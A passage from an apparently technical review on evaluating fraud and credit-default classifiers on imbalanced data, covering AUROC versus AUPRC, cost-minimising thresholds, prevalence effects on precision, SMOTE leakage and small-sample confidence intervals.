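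Some recent papers still advise against using ROC curves on imbalanced data. Velarde, Weichert and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification*, write that the ROC curve "is not recommended for imbalanced datasets". They argue that a classifier that makes every possible false positive error will still look good. This is incorrect, because its false positive rate is 1, the worst possible value. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for detecting rare classes, repeats the general claim and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier.

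Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2025) make the fullest recent case against AUROC in *Why ROC-AUC Alone Is Insufficient for Highly Imbalanced Data*. They wrongly claim that comparisons between pairs of negatives dominate AUROC, which compares only positives with negatives. Their results on the Credit Card Fraud data are more persuasive. At the default threshold, a random forest caught 113 of 148 frauds with 5 false alarms, and logistic regression caught 92 with 15. The random forest was better on both counts and had a higher AUPRC (0.821 against 0.708), but its AUROC was lower (0.934 against 0.953).

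Imani and colleagues also describe a dispute about whether AUPRC should depend on prevalence. Richardson and colleagues object that AUPRC depends on how researchers assembled the test set and penalises legitimate classifiers too heavily. Zhang and Geng reply that this dependence is useful as long as the model will face the same prevalence in use. The two positions are compatible because they suit different purposes. A payment company that tests on its own recent transactions wants a score that reflects how rare fraud is there, while a researcher comparing results from several datasets wants a score that doesn't vary with prevalence.

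### A fraud team and a lender

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when nobody knows yet how the model will be used, when missed positives are especially harmful, and when several groups should benefit equally. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are the more serious error and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing a few molecules for costly laboratory tests.

A fraud team that can review only the highest-scoring payments resembles the laboratory. AUPRC suits it better than AUROC, as the random forest example suggests, but still not very well. If analysts open all of the top 300 alerts, it makes no difference whether a fraud is in 1st or 2nd place, yet swapping those two places can change AUPRC more than any other adjacent swap. The only adjacent swap that affects the team is between places 300 and 301.

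A lender that scores every applicant to set interest rates or capital reserves uses the whole ranking. Errors in the middle of the ranking lead to wrong prices just as errors at the top do, so AUROC's equal weights are a reasonable default. Theorem 3 also implies that if salaried applicants rarely default and self-employed ones often do, choosing models by AUPRC could give the lender one that ranks the self-employed well and the salaried badly. But a lender that uses the score only to reject the riskiest 5% of applicants is in much the same position as the fraud team.

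### Measures for limited review capacity

When the limit on reviews is known, researchers can measure performance at that limit directly. If analysts can open k alerts, the two basic measures are

precision at k = frauds among the top k / k

recall at k = frauds among the top k / all frauds

Setting B is the case k = 300. At a fixed k, the two measures rank models in the same order, because both depend only on the number of frauds in the top k.

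Precision at k and recall at k both have ceilings that depend on k and the number of frauds. With 200 frauds in the data, precision at 2,000 cannot exceed 0.10, so Setting C's 0.08 is 80% of the maximum. Recall at 100 cannot exceed 0.50. When k equals the number of frauds, precision, recall and F1 are equal. *VAE-Inf* comes close to this by flagging the top 0.17% of scores on the Credit Card Fraud data, which matches that dataset's share of fraud. This rule allows a fair comparison between models that have no natural threshold, but a real team's capacity need not match the amount of fraud.

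The value of k should also scale with the number of payments in the test. A team that reviews 300 of every 100,000 payments should be tested at k = 3,000 on a million payments. If the team works through a new list each day, the test should rank each day's payments separately, because a single ranking over a month may put most of the top alerts on a few bad days.

Another approach is to fix the false positive rate and report recall. Researchers do this with a 5% limit for the Bank Account Fraud datasets, which contain synthetic applications to open an account. The limit makes sense there because a false positive may be an honest person who is refused an account, and it caps the share of honest applicants who could be refused this way. The workload can still be large, however. In the running example, a 5% false positive rate would mean 4,990 false alarms, so precision could not exceed 4% even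 if the model caught every fraud. For card payments, the limit would have to be far lower, such as the 0.18% of Setting B.

*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) instead limits the share of flags that are false (1 minus precision) and maximizes recall within that limit. The paper rejects AUROC because a small false positive rate can still produce many false alarms. It rejects AUPRC because that measures precision at a given recall, when the user wanted recall at a given precision. A 60% limit on false flags allows Setting B but not Setting C.

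### What the curves leave out

Neither the area under the precision-recall curve nor the area under the ROC curve depends on the threshold a company uses. Imani and colleagues' results for logistic regression show how much that can matter. They trained the model once on the original card payments and again after adding artificial frauds to the training data by two methods, SMOTE and ADASYN.

| Training data | Frauds caught, of 148 | False alarms | AUROC | AUPRC |
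|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 15 | 0.953 | 0.708 |
| With SMOTE | 130 | 2,019 | 0.968 | 0.705 |
| With ADASYN | 132 | 6,595 | 0.968 | 0.711 |

With SMOTE, both AUROC and AUPRC stayed nearly constant for logistic regression. Imani and colleagues take the nearly constant AUROC as evidence against that metric and say that AUPRC fell from 0.821 to 0.704, but the 0.821 is the random forest's score. The artificial frauds made the model assign higher probabilities of fraud in general, so many more payments passed the default threshold, while the overall quality of the ranking stayed about the same. A higher threshold would probably remove most of the extra false alarms, so the company would need to choose a threshold but might not need to replace the model.

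The curves also don't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a lender's model halved every applicant's probability of default, the ranking would not change, so AUROC, AUPRC and Gini would stay the same, but the lender would expect only half of its actual losses.

A default model can rank customers well and still understate their risk, so the ECB requires a separate calibration test for each rating grade and for the whole portfolio. From the number of customers and defaults, the bank calculates how plausible it is that the true default rate is no higher than the predicted one. For a grade with 1,000 customers and a predicted rate of 1%, about 10 defaults would be normal. If 18 customers default, the p-value is about 0.01, a strong sign that the model understates the risk.

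## Decision thresholds and the cost of errors

A model can rank records well and still flag none of them if the threshold is too high. Tanna and colleagues trained conventional models on loan data and flagged applicants at the standard threshold, a 0.5 predicted probability of default. The table shows four of their results.

| Data | Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Recall | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
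| Home Credit | Random forest | 0.739 | 0.920 | 0.5% | 0.055 |
| Home Credit | XGBoost | 0.719 | 0.919 | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Lending Club | XGBoost | 0.718 | 0.869 | 7.2% | 0.117 |
| Lending Club | LightGBM | 0.650 | 0.875 | 0.0% | 0.000 |

On Home Credit, XGBoost ranked applicants usefully, but its threshold flagged nobody, so its accuracy of 0.919 equals the share of applicants who repaid. Its AUROC was 0.72, meaning that a random defaulter ranked above a random repayer 72% of the time. If the scores of the two groups were normally distributed with equal variance, flagging the riskiest 10% of applicants would catch about 29% of defaulters, with a precision of about 23%. On Lending Club, LightGBM had the highest accuracy of the four models tested but found no defaulters, while XGBoost had the lowest accuracy and the highest recall.

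Tanna and colleagues deliberately left the thresholds untuned so that later adjustments wouldn't obscure how the choice of in-context examples affects pretrained models for tables. Their results therefore don't show that conventional models can't detect defaults.

A threshold of 0.5 flags an applicant only if default is more likely than repayment. If 8% of applicants default, the prior odds of default are 8 to 92, so an applicant's details must be more than 11.5 times as common among defaulters as among repayers. Few loan applications provide evidence that strong. In the running example, where 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, the required ratio is 499.

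Tanna and colleagues say that models collapse to the majority class when prevalence falls below roughly 10%, but this also depends on how distinctive the positives are. Imani and colleagues' random forest caught most card frauds at the default threshold, even though prevalence was only 0.17%.

### The cost-minimising rule

Standard learning methods aim for accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5, as Elkan (2001) explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. That threshold is right only if both errors cost the same. Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, derive the rule for payments. Suppose that a review costs c whether or not the payment turns out to be fraudulent, and that a fraud nobody reviews loses L. For a payment with fraud probability p:

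- flagging it costs c;
- leaving it alone costs p × L on average.

Flagging is cheaper when p × L > c, so the best threshold is

p = c / L

With a loss L of 300 and a review cost of 5, the threshold is 5/300, or 1.7%, so a payment with a 2% chance of being fraudulent is still worth reviewing. L should include only the loss that a review can prevent. If reviews recover half the money on average, L is 150 and the threshold doubles.

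Elkan's general version also covers cases where a false alarm and a correct alert cost different amounts. Let a be the extra cost of flagging an honest payment instead of leaving it alone, and m the extra cost of missing a fraud instead of catching it. The threshold is then a / (a + m). Here a is 5 and m is 295, which again gives 1.7%. The threshold is 0.5 when a and m are equal.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, as Golgoon, Domeniconi and colleagues (2026) show in *From Prediction to Decision*. They tested a transformer model on simulated card payments, of which 0.11% were fraudulent, and set the thresholds from a cost matrix. The standard model flagged 0.12% of payments. After further training with extra weight on frauds, it flagged 2.4%, and the result was worse than flagging nothing, although AUPRC had barely changed. When the ranking is good but the probabilities are poorly calibrated,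 a company can recalibrate them or search a separate validation set for the threshold that saves the most money.

### The three settings in money

Net savings are the losses avoided minus the cost of all reviews. The table applies a loss of 300 per fraud to the running example, with two possible review costs.

| | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses avoided | 0 | 36,000 | 48,000 |
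| Net savings, review cost 5 | 0 | 34,500 | 38,000 |
| Net savings, review cost 20 | 0 | 30,000 | 8,000 |
| Accuracy | 0.9980 | 0.9974 | 0.9812 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.9970 | 0.9977 | 0.9888 |

At a review cost of 5, Setting C saves the most, yet accuracy and weighted F1 both rank it last. Positive-class F1 and MCC also rank it below Setting B. Balanced accuracy ranks it first, but it also ranks it first at a review cost of 20, where Setting C saves only about a quarter as much as Setting B.

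The reversal occurs because 2.4% of the flags that Setting C adds are frauds. That share is above the 1.7% threshold for a review cost of 5 but below the 6.7% threshold for a review cost of 20.

In *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025) weight each class in the accuracy calculation by the cost of misclassifying it. They prove that this weighted accuracy ranks models exactly as total cost does if every error of the same kind costs the same. At a review cost of 5, each fraud counts as much as 59 honest payments, and the three settings score 0.894, 0.956 and 0.962. These scores rank the settings correctly, but a model that detects nothing still scores 0.89. Net savings are easier to interpret because they are zero for that model.

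### When the loss depends on the amount

A missed fraud of €1,000 costs more than one of €10, so Höppner and colleagues give each payment its own threshold, equal to the cost of a review divided by the payment amount. If a review costs €10, a €1,000 payment should be flagged when its fraud probability is above 1%. If the probability is 10%, the expected loss is €100, ten times the cost of the review.

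A payment smaller than the review cost is never worth flagging under this rule. In the Credit Card Fraud data, about a third of the frauds were for less than €1.10. Ignoring all of them would limit a model's recall to about two thirds but lose almost no money directly.

However, the amount may understate the damage, because stopping a small fraud can prevent a larger one. Elkan's card payment example allows for this by valuing the refusal of a fraudulent payment at $20 beyond the amount saved. Refusing an honest payment costs $20 in customer annoyance, and approving one earns 2% of the amount. The threshold for refusing a payment is then a fraud probability of about 40% for $10, 15% for $100 and 4% for $1,000.

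Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten (2015), in *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees*, measure the result as a share of what the company would lose without a model:

savings = (cost without a model − cost with the model) / cost without a model

The cost without a model is the cost of flagging nothing or flagging everything, whichever is lower. In the running example, at a review cost of 5, flagging nothing costs 60,000 and flagging everything costs 500,000. Setting B therefore saves 34,500 of the 60,000, or 57.5%, and Setting C saves 63.3%. Negative savings mean the company would be better off without the model.

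The measure was tested on 236,735 European card payments, 1.5% of them fraudulent. The table compares each model's ordinary decisions with decisions that minimise expected cost.

| Model | Savings, ordinary | Savings, cost-based | F1, ordinary | F1, cost-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.009 | 0.455 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| Decision tree | 0.318 | 0.605 | 0.446 | 0.214 |
| Random forest | 0.334 | 0.641 | 0.206 | 0.205 |

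The decision tree's savings nearly doubled while its F1 fell by half. Anyone choosing by F1 would have kept the ordinary tree, which saved less than half as much as the random forest with cost-based decisions.

Savings and F1 sometimes conflict and sometimes improve together. Höppner and colleagues trained two kinds of model directly on costs. On a bank's private data, one of them had the highest savings and the lowest F1 of the four models compared. On the public Credit Card Fraud data, both cost-trained models beat their ordinary counterparts on savings, precision, recall and F1.

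Varying the threshold with the payment amount may add little once a single threshold is well chosen. For the standard model of Golgoon and colleagues, the best single threshold was about 0.04 and gave a utility of 1.15 per 1,000 payments, compared with 1.17 for thresholds that varied with the amount. Flagging nothing gave 0.19, and perfect decisions gave 1.58. They scaled utility by bands of payment size, so the gain from varying the threshold could be larger for a bank with a few very large transfers.

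### Refusing a good borrower

In lending, a false alarm costs the profit on a loan the borrower would have repaid. If a good loan earns g and a bad one loses l, the lender should refuse applicants whose default probability is above g / (g + l). With a profit of 100 and a loss of 750, the threshold is 11.8%.

These costs are easy to get wrong. The German credit data come with a cost matrix that assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good applicant, 5 to accepting a bad one and 0 to correct decisions. Elkan calls it incoherent because refusing an applicant leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not that person would have repaid. In a consistent version, every refusal is worth 0, a good loan +1 and a bad loan −5.

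The two versions differ only by a constant for each good applicant, so both give a threshold of one sixth and rank models identically on the same applicants. Only the consistent version gives the bank's actual profit, so only its results can be compared across different groups of applicants.

Correa Bahnsen and colleagues add that a bank will lend a refused applicant's money to someone else. If 8% of borrowers default on average, the replacement loan is worth 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 750 = 32. The bank should then refuse any applicant whose default probability is above 8%, because that loan would be worth less than 32. Their cost matrix includes the replacement loan only when the refused applicant would have repaid. This breaks Elkan's consistency rule, though here it only moves the threshold from 8% to 8.3%.

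On one set of consumer loans with 6.7% defaults, cost-based decisions raised the random forest's savings from 0.147 to 0.492 but lowered the decision tree's from 0.193 to 0.105. Poor probability estimates are a likely cause of the decision tree's drop, since Elkan warns that probabilities from decision trees need smoothing before use.

A lender also doesn't know in advance how much of a defaulted loan it will recover. The expected maximum profit measure, which *The foundations of cost-sensitive causal classification* (2020) sets out, deals with this in three steps:

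1. Describe the possible costs and benefits by a probability distribution.
2. For each possible set of values, find the most profitable threshold and the profit it gives.
3. Average those profits over the distribution.

If a default could cost either 750 or 250, for example, the calculation would use a threshold of 11.8% for the higher cost and 28.6% for the lower one. *Profit Driven Decision Trees for Churn Prediction* (2017) explains that the method also gives the most profitable share of customers to target when a company is trying to keep customers from leaving. For a lender, this would be the share of applicants to refuse.

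Sometimes the costs make the same decision best in almost every case, whatever the model predicts. Golgoon and colleagues also tested a set of Czech loans, where their cost matrix made it worthwhile to intervene on nearly every loan. The model closed 86% of the gap between never intervening and perfect decisions, but always intervening would have done about as well. The model's savings score would be near zero, because the savings measure compares it with the cheaper of the two constant policies.

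### Thresholds that maximise F1

Many researchers have no cost figures and choose the threshold with the highest F1. *V4FinBench* does this for its company-distress forecasts. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if a model's probabilities are calibrated, this threshold is half the highest F1 the model can reach.

This is because, as explained for Settings B and C, extra flags raise F1 only if the share of positives among them exceeds half the current F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same result with calculus.

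This threshold implies how many false alarms one more caught fraud is worth. If Setting B's F1 of 0.48 is the best that the fraud model can reach, the threshold is 0.24, and one more caught fraud is worth about three more false alarms. By the rule c / L, a missed fraud would then cost about four times as much as a review, but in the running example it costs 60 times as much.

The relative cost that F1 implies for the two errors also changes with the quality of the model. In V4FinBench, XGBoost has an F1 of 0.465 for current-year distress and 0.045 for distress five years ahead. With calibrated probabilities, the thresholds that maximise F1 would be roughly 23% and 2%. Maximising F1 therefore implies that a missed company costs about 4 times as much as a review in the first task and about 44 times as much in the second, although the lender's costs have not changed.

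Lipton and colleagues show that in the extreme case where a model gives every record the same probability, flagging every record maximises expected F1. If that probability were 0.2%, the cost rule with a threshold of 1.7% would flag nothing.

Whether the target is F1 or savings, researchers should choose the threshold on validation data and apply it unchanged to the test data. A threshold tuned on the test data will partly fit chance patterns in that sample, so the reported score will be too high. The danger is greatest when there are few positives. If the test data contain three frauds, for example, someone could set the threshold just below the lowest-scoring fraud and report 100% recall. V4FinBench avoids tuning the threshold on test data. It also keeps all of a company's records in the same split, so no company appears in both validation and test data.

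### What if the costs are uncertain?

Lombardo and colleagues point out that the standard metrics contain cost assumptions, so a company that doesn't know what a missed fraud or a review costs can't avoid such assumptions by using those metrics. In the running example, choosing a threshold by accuracy amounts to assuming that a missed fraud costs twice as much as a review, and choosing by balanced accuracy amounts to assuming that it costs 500 times as much. The company's own estimate of this ratio, even a rough one, is unlikely to be uncertain across so wide a range.

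The company can also calculate the results over a range of costs. Only the ratio of the loss to the review cost affects the ranking, so only one of them needs to vary. The table keeps the loss at 300 and varies the review cost.

| Review cost | Net savings, A | Net savings, B | Net savings, C | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 35,400 | 44,000 | C |
| 5 | 0 | 34,500 | 38,000 | C |
| 10 | 0 | 33,000 | 28,000 | B |
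| 20 | 0 | 30,000 | 8,000 | B |
| 50 | 0 | 21,000 | −52,000 | B |

Setting C is best when a review costs less than about 7, Setting B between 7 and 120, and Setting A above 120. The company therefore needs to know only whether a review costs more or less than 7, which is much easier to find out than the exact cost.

The table also shows that wrongly choosing Setting C would be the worse mistake. If the company chooses Setting C and a review costs 20, it saves 22,000 less than it could have. If it chooses Setting B and a review costs 5, it saves only 3,500 less. If both costs are equally likely, Setting B saves 32,250 on average and Setting C saves 23,000.

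The expected maximum profit for the same two costs would be 34,000, because that measure uses Setting C when reviews are cheap and Setting B when they are expensive. It suits a company that can change its threshold after learning the costs, but it overstates the expected profit for one that must choose a threshold beforehand.

The result of averaging over costs also depends on the distribution chosen. The H measure, an alternative to AUROC, averages a model's costs over a range of cost ratios. Lombardo and colleagues describe the default distribution recommended for users with no cost information, which centres on equal costs for the two errors. It gives a probability below one in a thousand to a cost ratio as lopsided as the running example's 59 to 1. In their simulations, H tracked total cost poorly with this default when positives were rare and expensive to miss, but tracked it well when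 the distribution matched the actual costs.

Golgoon and colleagues varied the cost of a false alarm from a quarter to eight times their original figure. The standard model's utility fell from 1.21 to 1.00, still far above the 0.19 for flagging nothing, and a version they had fine-tuned on costs had higher utility at every cost tested. But they recalculated the thresholds for each cost, so the test shows that the ranking of the two models is robust without showing whether a company can safely use a threshold based on the wrong costs.

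Using one average loss for all frauds can also mislead. Lombardo and colleagues ran another simulation, of customers leaving a company. Weighted accuracy based on average costs gave much the same ranking of outcomes as the true total cost, unless about 2% of customers or fewer brought in more than about 60% of revenue. The simulated predictions were random, so errors were no more likely for large customers than for small ones. If a real fraud model tends to miss the largest frauds, losses could be far higher than the average suggests, even if the amounts are less concentrated.

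## How the make-up of the test set changes the scores

In the running example, Setting C flags 2,000 of 100,000 payments, and 160 of those flags are frauds. Suppose the company had tested the model on all 200 frauds but only 200 of the honest payments. The same model at the same threshold would still catch 160 frauds, but it would raise only about four false alarms. Its precision would rise from 8% to 98%, and its positive-class F1 from 0.15 to 0.88.

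### Precision at any prevalence

A model flags a share TPR of the positives (the true positive rate, or recall) and a share FPR of the negatives (the false positive rate). If the prevalence is π, true positives make up π × TPR of all records and false alarms make up (1 − π) × FPR. Precision is therefore

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* that the true positive and false positive rates don't depend on prevalence, so a single test is enough to estimate precision at any prevalence. Setting C's precision falls from 98% at a prevalence of 50% to 83% at 10%, 47% at 2% and 8% at 0.2%.

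If a paper reports precision without the false positive rate, the same formula in terms of odds is easier to use:

precision / (1 − precision) = (TPR / FPR) × π / (1 − π)

Moving from a balanced test set to one with a prevalence of 0.2% divides the odds that a flagged case is a true positive by 499. Rounding then matters so much that a precision printed as 0.98 on the balanced set could be between 7% and 12% at the lower prevalence, and one printed as 1.00 could be between 29% and 100%.

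Changing the prevalence can also change which model ranks first. For example, as fraud becomes rarer, Setting B overtakes Setting C on F1 at a prevalence of about 4.6%. Brabec and colleagues show that rankings by AUPRC can switch in the same way, and they warn that researchers could pick the prevalence at which their own method ranks first.

| Score | Affected by prevalence? | How to convert it |
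|---|---|---|
| Recall, false positive rate | no | |
| Balanced accuracy, Youden's J | no | |
| AUROC, Gini | no | |
| Precision | yes | use the formula above |
| F1 for the rare class | yes | convert precision, then combine it with the unchanged recall |
| Accuracy, weighted F1, macro F1, MCC | yes | rebuild the confusion matrix from TPR, FPR and the new prevalence |
| AUPRC | yes | convert precision at every threshold; the area alone is not enough |

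The "no" entries hold on average. Any single small test will still vary by chance.

In *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019) checked the conversion on the Credit Card Fraud data. Their formula for AUPRC at a chosen prevalence gave almost the same values as the average of 1,000 random undersamplings. They suggest using the formula to monitor models. If the share of fraud and AUPRC both fall over several months, a company can't tell whether its model has become worse until it recalculates AUPRC at a fixed prevalence. That prevalence should be close to the real one, because on four datasets with under 1% positives, scores recalculated at 50% prevalence ranked models more like AUROC than like the original scores.

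The conversion assumes that the two settings differ only in their amounts of fraud and honest business. If fraud becomes more common because criminals have found a new method, recall will probably change too, and the company needs a new test.

### Balanced tests in published work

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* reports the precision of five models on a balanced and an unbalanced test set. The unbalanced set had 123 frauds and 71,079 honest payments. The balanced set included enough artificial frauds to make the two classes equal in size. The last column shows the odds formula applied to the precision on the balanced set.

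| Model | Precision, balanced test | Precision, original test | Converted from balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.974 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| XGBoost | 0.992 | 0.165 | 0.170 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.997 | 0.356 | 0.365 |
| Random forest | 0.998 | 0.402 | 0.409 |
| Neural network | 0.999 | 0.608 | 0.611 |

The close match follows mostly from arithmetic, because both tests seem to contain the same legitimate payments and therefore the same false alarms. But the table shows that a balanced test can hide large differences between models. The five models are within 2.5 percentage points of each other on the balanced test, while their precision on the original test ranges from 6% to 61%.

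In *DetoxBench*, Chakraborty, Xia and colleagues (2024) tested language models on eight collections of text, including scam emails and fake job adverts. They randomly removed harmless texts to balance the test sets. They report weighted scores only for a task with several categories of misogyny. For fake job adverts, they give a recall of 85% and a precision of 48% as an example of how Cohere's models catch most fraud but also produce false positives. On a balanced test, flagging every advert gives a precision of 50%. A model with those scores flags 85% of the fake adverts and about 92% of the genuine ones, which is slightly worse than chance. In the original collection, where 866 of 17,880 adverts are fake, its precision would be 4.5%.

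Anthropic's Claude models had a precision above 90% and a recall below 10% on toxic chat messages, and Chakraborty and colleagues suggest such models for uses that need high precision. The same conversion weakens this recommendation, because a precision of 90% falls to 42% when 7.3% of messages are toxic, as in the original data.

Feng and colleagues compared language models with the best published results of specialised models. According to a footnote, the specialised results for Credit Card Fraud and Porto Seguro came from studies that had balanced their test data. The Porto Seguro results include an accuracy of 0.868 and an MCC of 0.728. A model that classifies 86.8% of each class correctly has an MCC of 0.74 on a balanced test set but only 0.35 at a prevalence of 3%, as in the Porto Seguro data used to test the language models.

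### Rebalancing the training data

Developers can train a model on any mix of classes, as long as they test it on realistic data or convert the results. But training on extra positives distorts the model's probabilities, which then need correcting.

It is less clear whether balancing the training data improves detection. When Velarde and colleagues balanced the training data for XGBoost using only real records, F1 rose from 0.771 to 0.794 on a test set with 25% positives but fell from 0.428 to 0.397 on one with 5% positives.

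With balanced training data throughout, their F1 was 0.86 on a balanced test set and 0.40 on the test set with 5% positives. If precision and recall were equal on the balanced set, the change in class balance alone would lower F1 to 0.39, so the model may have separated the classes about equally well on both.

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* found a small benefit from raising the share of fraud in the training data to between 1% and 2.5%. The random forest caught 103 of the 123 test frauds instead of 97, while its precision fell from 0.94 to 0.89. But the paper chose that share using test-set results, so the gain is probably overstated.

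### Creating artificial frauds before the split

SMOTE, the most common method for creating artificial positives, picks a fraud a and one of its nearest fraudulent neighbours b. It then places a new fraud at a random point on the line between them:

new fraud = a + δ × (b − a), with δ between 0 and 1

Researchers can balance a dataset by adding artificial frauds, each a point between two real ones. If they do this before they split the data, an artificial fraud may go into the test set while the two real frauds it came from go into the training set. The model then has to recognise a point between two frauds it has already seen. Artificial frauds in the training set may also come from real frauds in the test set. Even without this leak between the two sets, balancing the test set raises precision.

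Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, reviewed 20 studies of card fraud and found or suspected this mistake in about half of them. One of those studies reported a recall of 100% and a precision of 99.9%. Hayat and Magnier then made the mistake on purpose with a simple neural network, which reached a recall of 99.9%.

Readers often can't tell whether a study made this mistake. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) found that 34 of 71 studies of SMOTE methods report resampling only the training data, while 36 don't specify. It also describes more than 20 studies on predicting premature birth whose near-perfect scores fell sharply when other researchers split the data before resampling.

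Weighting the frauds more heavily in training does not cause this leak, because it creates no new records. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) found that, in data about customers leaving a telephone company, balancing before the split inflated the scores with SMOTE but not with class weights.

Removing legitimate payments before the split can also leak test cases into training. The class counts in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* suggest that the undersampling came first in one experiment. The reduced data contained all 492 frauds, and about three quarters of them went into training. The paper then tested the models on the original test set, so they had probably already trained on most of its 123 frauds.

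### How much can 13 frauds show?

Tan and colleagues tested language models on 8,000 PaySim transactions, of which 13 were fraudulent. With similar past transactions added to the prompt, each of the six models caught 11 of the 13, a recall of 0.85. The 95% interval for that recall runs from 0.58 to 0.96.

This is a Wilson interval. If the true recall is p and the test has n frauds, the observed recall has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n]. The interval contains every value of p for which the observed recall r is within 1.96 standard errors. Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives

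[r + z²/(2n) ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler textbook method calculates the standard error from r instead of p. For 11 out of 13, it gives an interval of 0.65 to 1.04, which includes impossible values above 1.

The agreement between the six models adds little evidence. For 11 of the 13 frauds, every retrieved example was fraudulent, and for the other two, every example was legitimate. The models often followed the majority of their examples, so their recalls were bound to be similar.

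Other tests are smaller still. Feng and colleagues list 3,418 test records for Credit Card Fraud, which at 0.17% would include about six frauds. A model that caught five of the six would have an interval from 0.44 to 0.97. (The 3,418 probably include validation records, because the 2,278-record test set described earlier has only three frauds.)

Wilson's formula works for simple proportions such as recall. For F1, MCC or AUPRC, researchers can use the bootstrap:

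1. Draw a new test set of the same size at random from the old one, so that some records appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the score on the new set.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

The bootstrap can't make up for having too few frauds in the test set. If a model catches 13 out of 13 frauds, every resampled set also gives a recall of 1, so the interval has no width. Wilson's formula gives an interval of 0.77 to 1.00. With only three frauds in the test set, about 5% of the resampled sets contain no fraud.

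### Separating two models

When two models are tested on the same frauds, only the frauds that one catches and the other misses help to tell them apart. If the models are equally good, either one is equally likely to be the one that catches each of these frauds. McNemar's test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if that were true. Six such frauds all caught by the same model give a p-value of 0.03, while five give 0.06. A test set with fewer than six frauds therefore can't show a significant difference in recall at the usual 5% level.

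On PaySim, a random forest caught all 13 frauds, two more than the language models. The p-value for that difference is 0.5. In the first experiment of *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, the random forest caught 97 frauds and XGBoost caught 94. Even if the random forest caught every fraud that XGBoost caught, the p-value for the difference would be 0.25.

The next table shows roughly how many frauds the test set needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in recall at the 5% significance level. The middle column assumes that 2% of all frauds are caught by the weaker model but missed by the stronger one.

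| True recalls | Models mostly miss the same frauds | Models miss frauds independently |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.70 | 110 | 360 |
| 0.80 and 0.85 | 280 | 910 |

The whole Credit Card Fraud dataset has 492 frauds, so a test on a quarter of it can reliably detect only large differences.

According to *Classifier comparison using precision* (2016), McNemar's test can also compare two models' accuracy, but comparing their precision requires other methods. Two models flag different records, so their precisions have different denominators. One solution is to bootstrap the difference in precision, scoring both models on the same resampled test sets.

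### Keeping every fraud and reweighting the rest

Language models are slow and costly to run on millions of records, so researchers test them on samples. Tan and colleagues kept the original class ratio, so their test set contained only 13 of PaySim's 8,213 frauds. A test set with 1,000 frauds and 7,000 legitimate transactions would have needed the same number of predictions and measured a recall of 0.85 to within about 0.02. Its estimate of the false positive rate would have been only slightly less precise.

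The researcher then has to count each honest payment as many times as the number of payments it represents. Suppose the company in the running example keeps all 200 frauds and samples 10,000 of the 99,800 honest payments. Setting B would raise about 18 false alarms, each standing for 9.98, so the estimated total is 180 and precision is 0.40 as before. Without this weighting, precision would be far too high, as *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) warns. The interval for recall would be 0.53 to 0.67, while a sample of the same size with the original class ratio would have about 20 frauds and an interval of 0.39 to 0.78.

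A test set can leave out only so many honest payments. With only 200 of them, Setting B would have a 70% chance of raising no false alarms. Its measured precision would then be 1.00, which can't be usefully converted to another prevalence. Brabec and colleagues prove that if recall and the false positive rate are each known to within 20% of their value, the range for precision is at most 0.20 wide at any prevalence. Measuring the false positive rate that closely takes about 100 false alarms, which means roughly 53,000 honest payments for Setting B and 5,000 for Setting C.

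### Splitting by time and by customer

A random split can put Tuesday's frauds in the training set and Monday's in the test set. In use, a model can learn only from past transactions, and fraudsters change their methods. Hayat and Magnier list the lack of time-based testing among the recurring flaws in card-fraud research.

Velarde and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 records and tested it on five later blocks of 2,500. Its F1 averaged 0.87, the same as for models retrained before each block, but fell slightly in the last two blocks. The data had 45% positives, though, so this is weak evidence about how stable a fraud model would be with 0.2% positives.

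The examples in a language model's prompt should also be older than the transaction being classified, because a system in use would not have later ones. Tan and colleagues chose their test transactions at random and retrieved examples from the remaining data, so some examples may have been more recent than the transaction.

A thief may use one stolen card several times in an hour, and a random split can put some of those payments in the training data and others in the test data. The model may then recognise the card rather than the fraud. A split by customer prevents this by keeping all of a person's records in the same set. But a bank that mostly scores existing customers will have their history when it uses the model, so a split by time alone may be more realistic. A lender that scores new applicants needs to split by both customer and time.

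The Credit Card Fraud data allow neither to be done well. They cover only two days and contain no card number.

### Frauds that nobody has reported yet

Fraud labels can be wrong because, as Velarde and colleagues note, it can take months to realise that an activity was anomalous. The labels on the most recent records are therefore the least reliable.

The effect depends on which frauds lack a label. Suppose a random quarter of the 200 frauds in the running example have not been reported. In Setting B, 90 of the 120 caught frauds are labelled as fraud and the other 30 are counted as false alarms. Measured precision falls from 0.40 to 0.30, while recall stays at 90/150 = 0.60.

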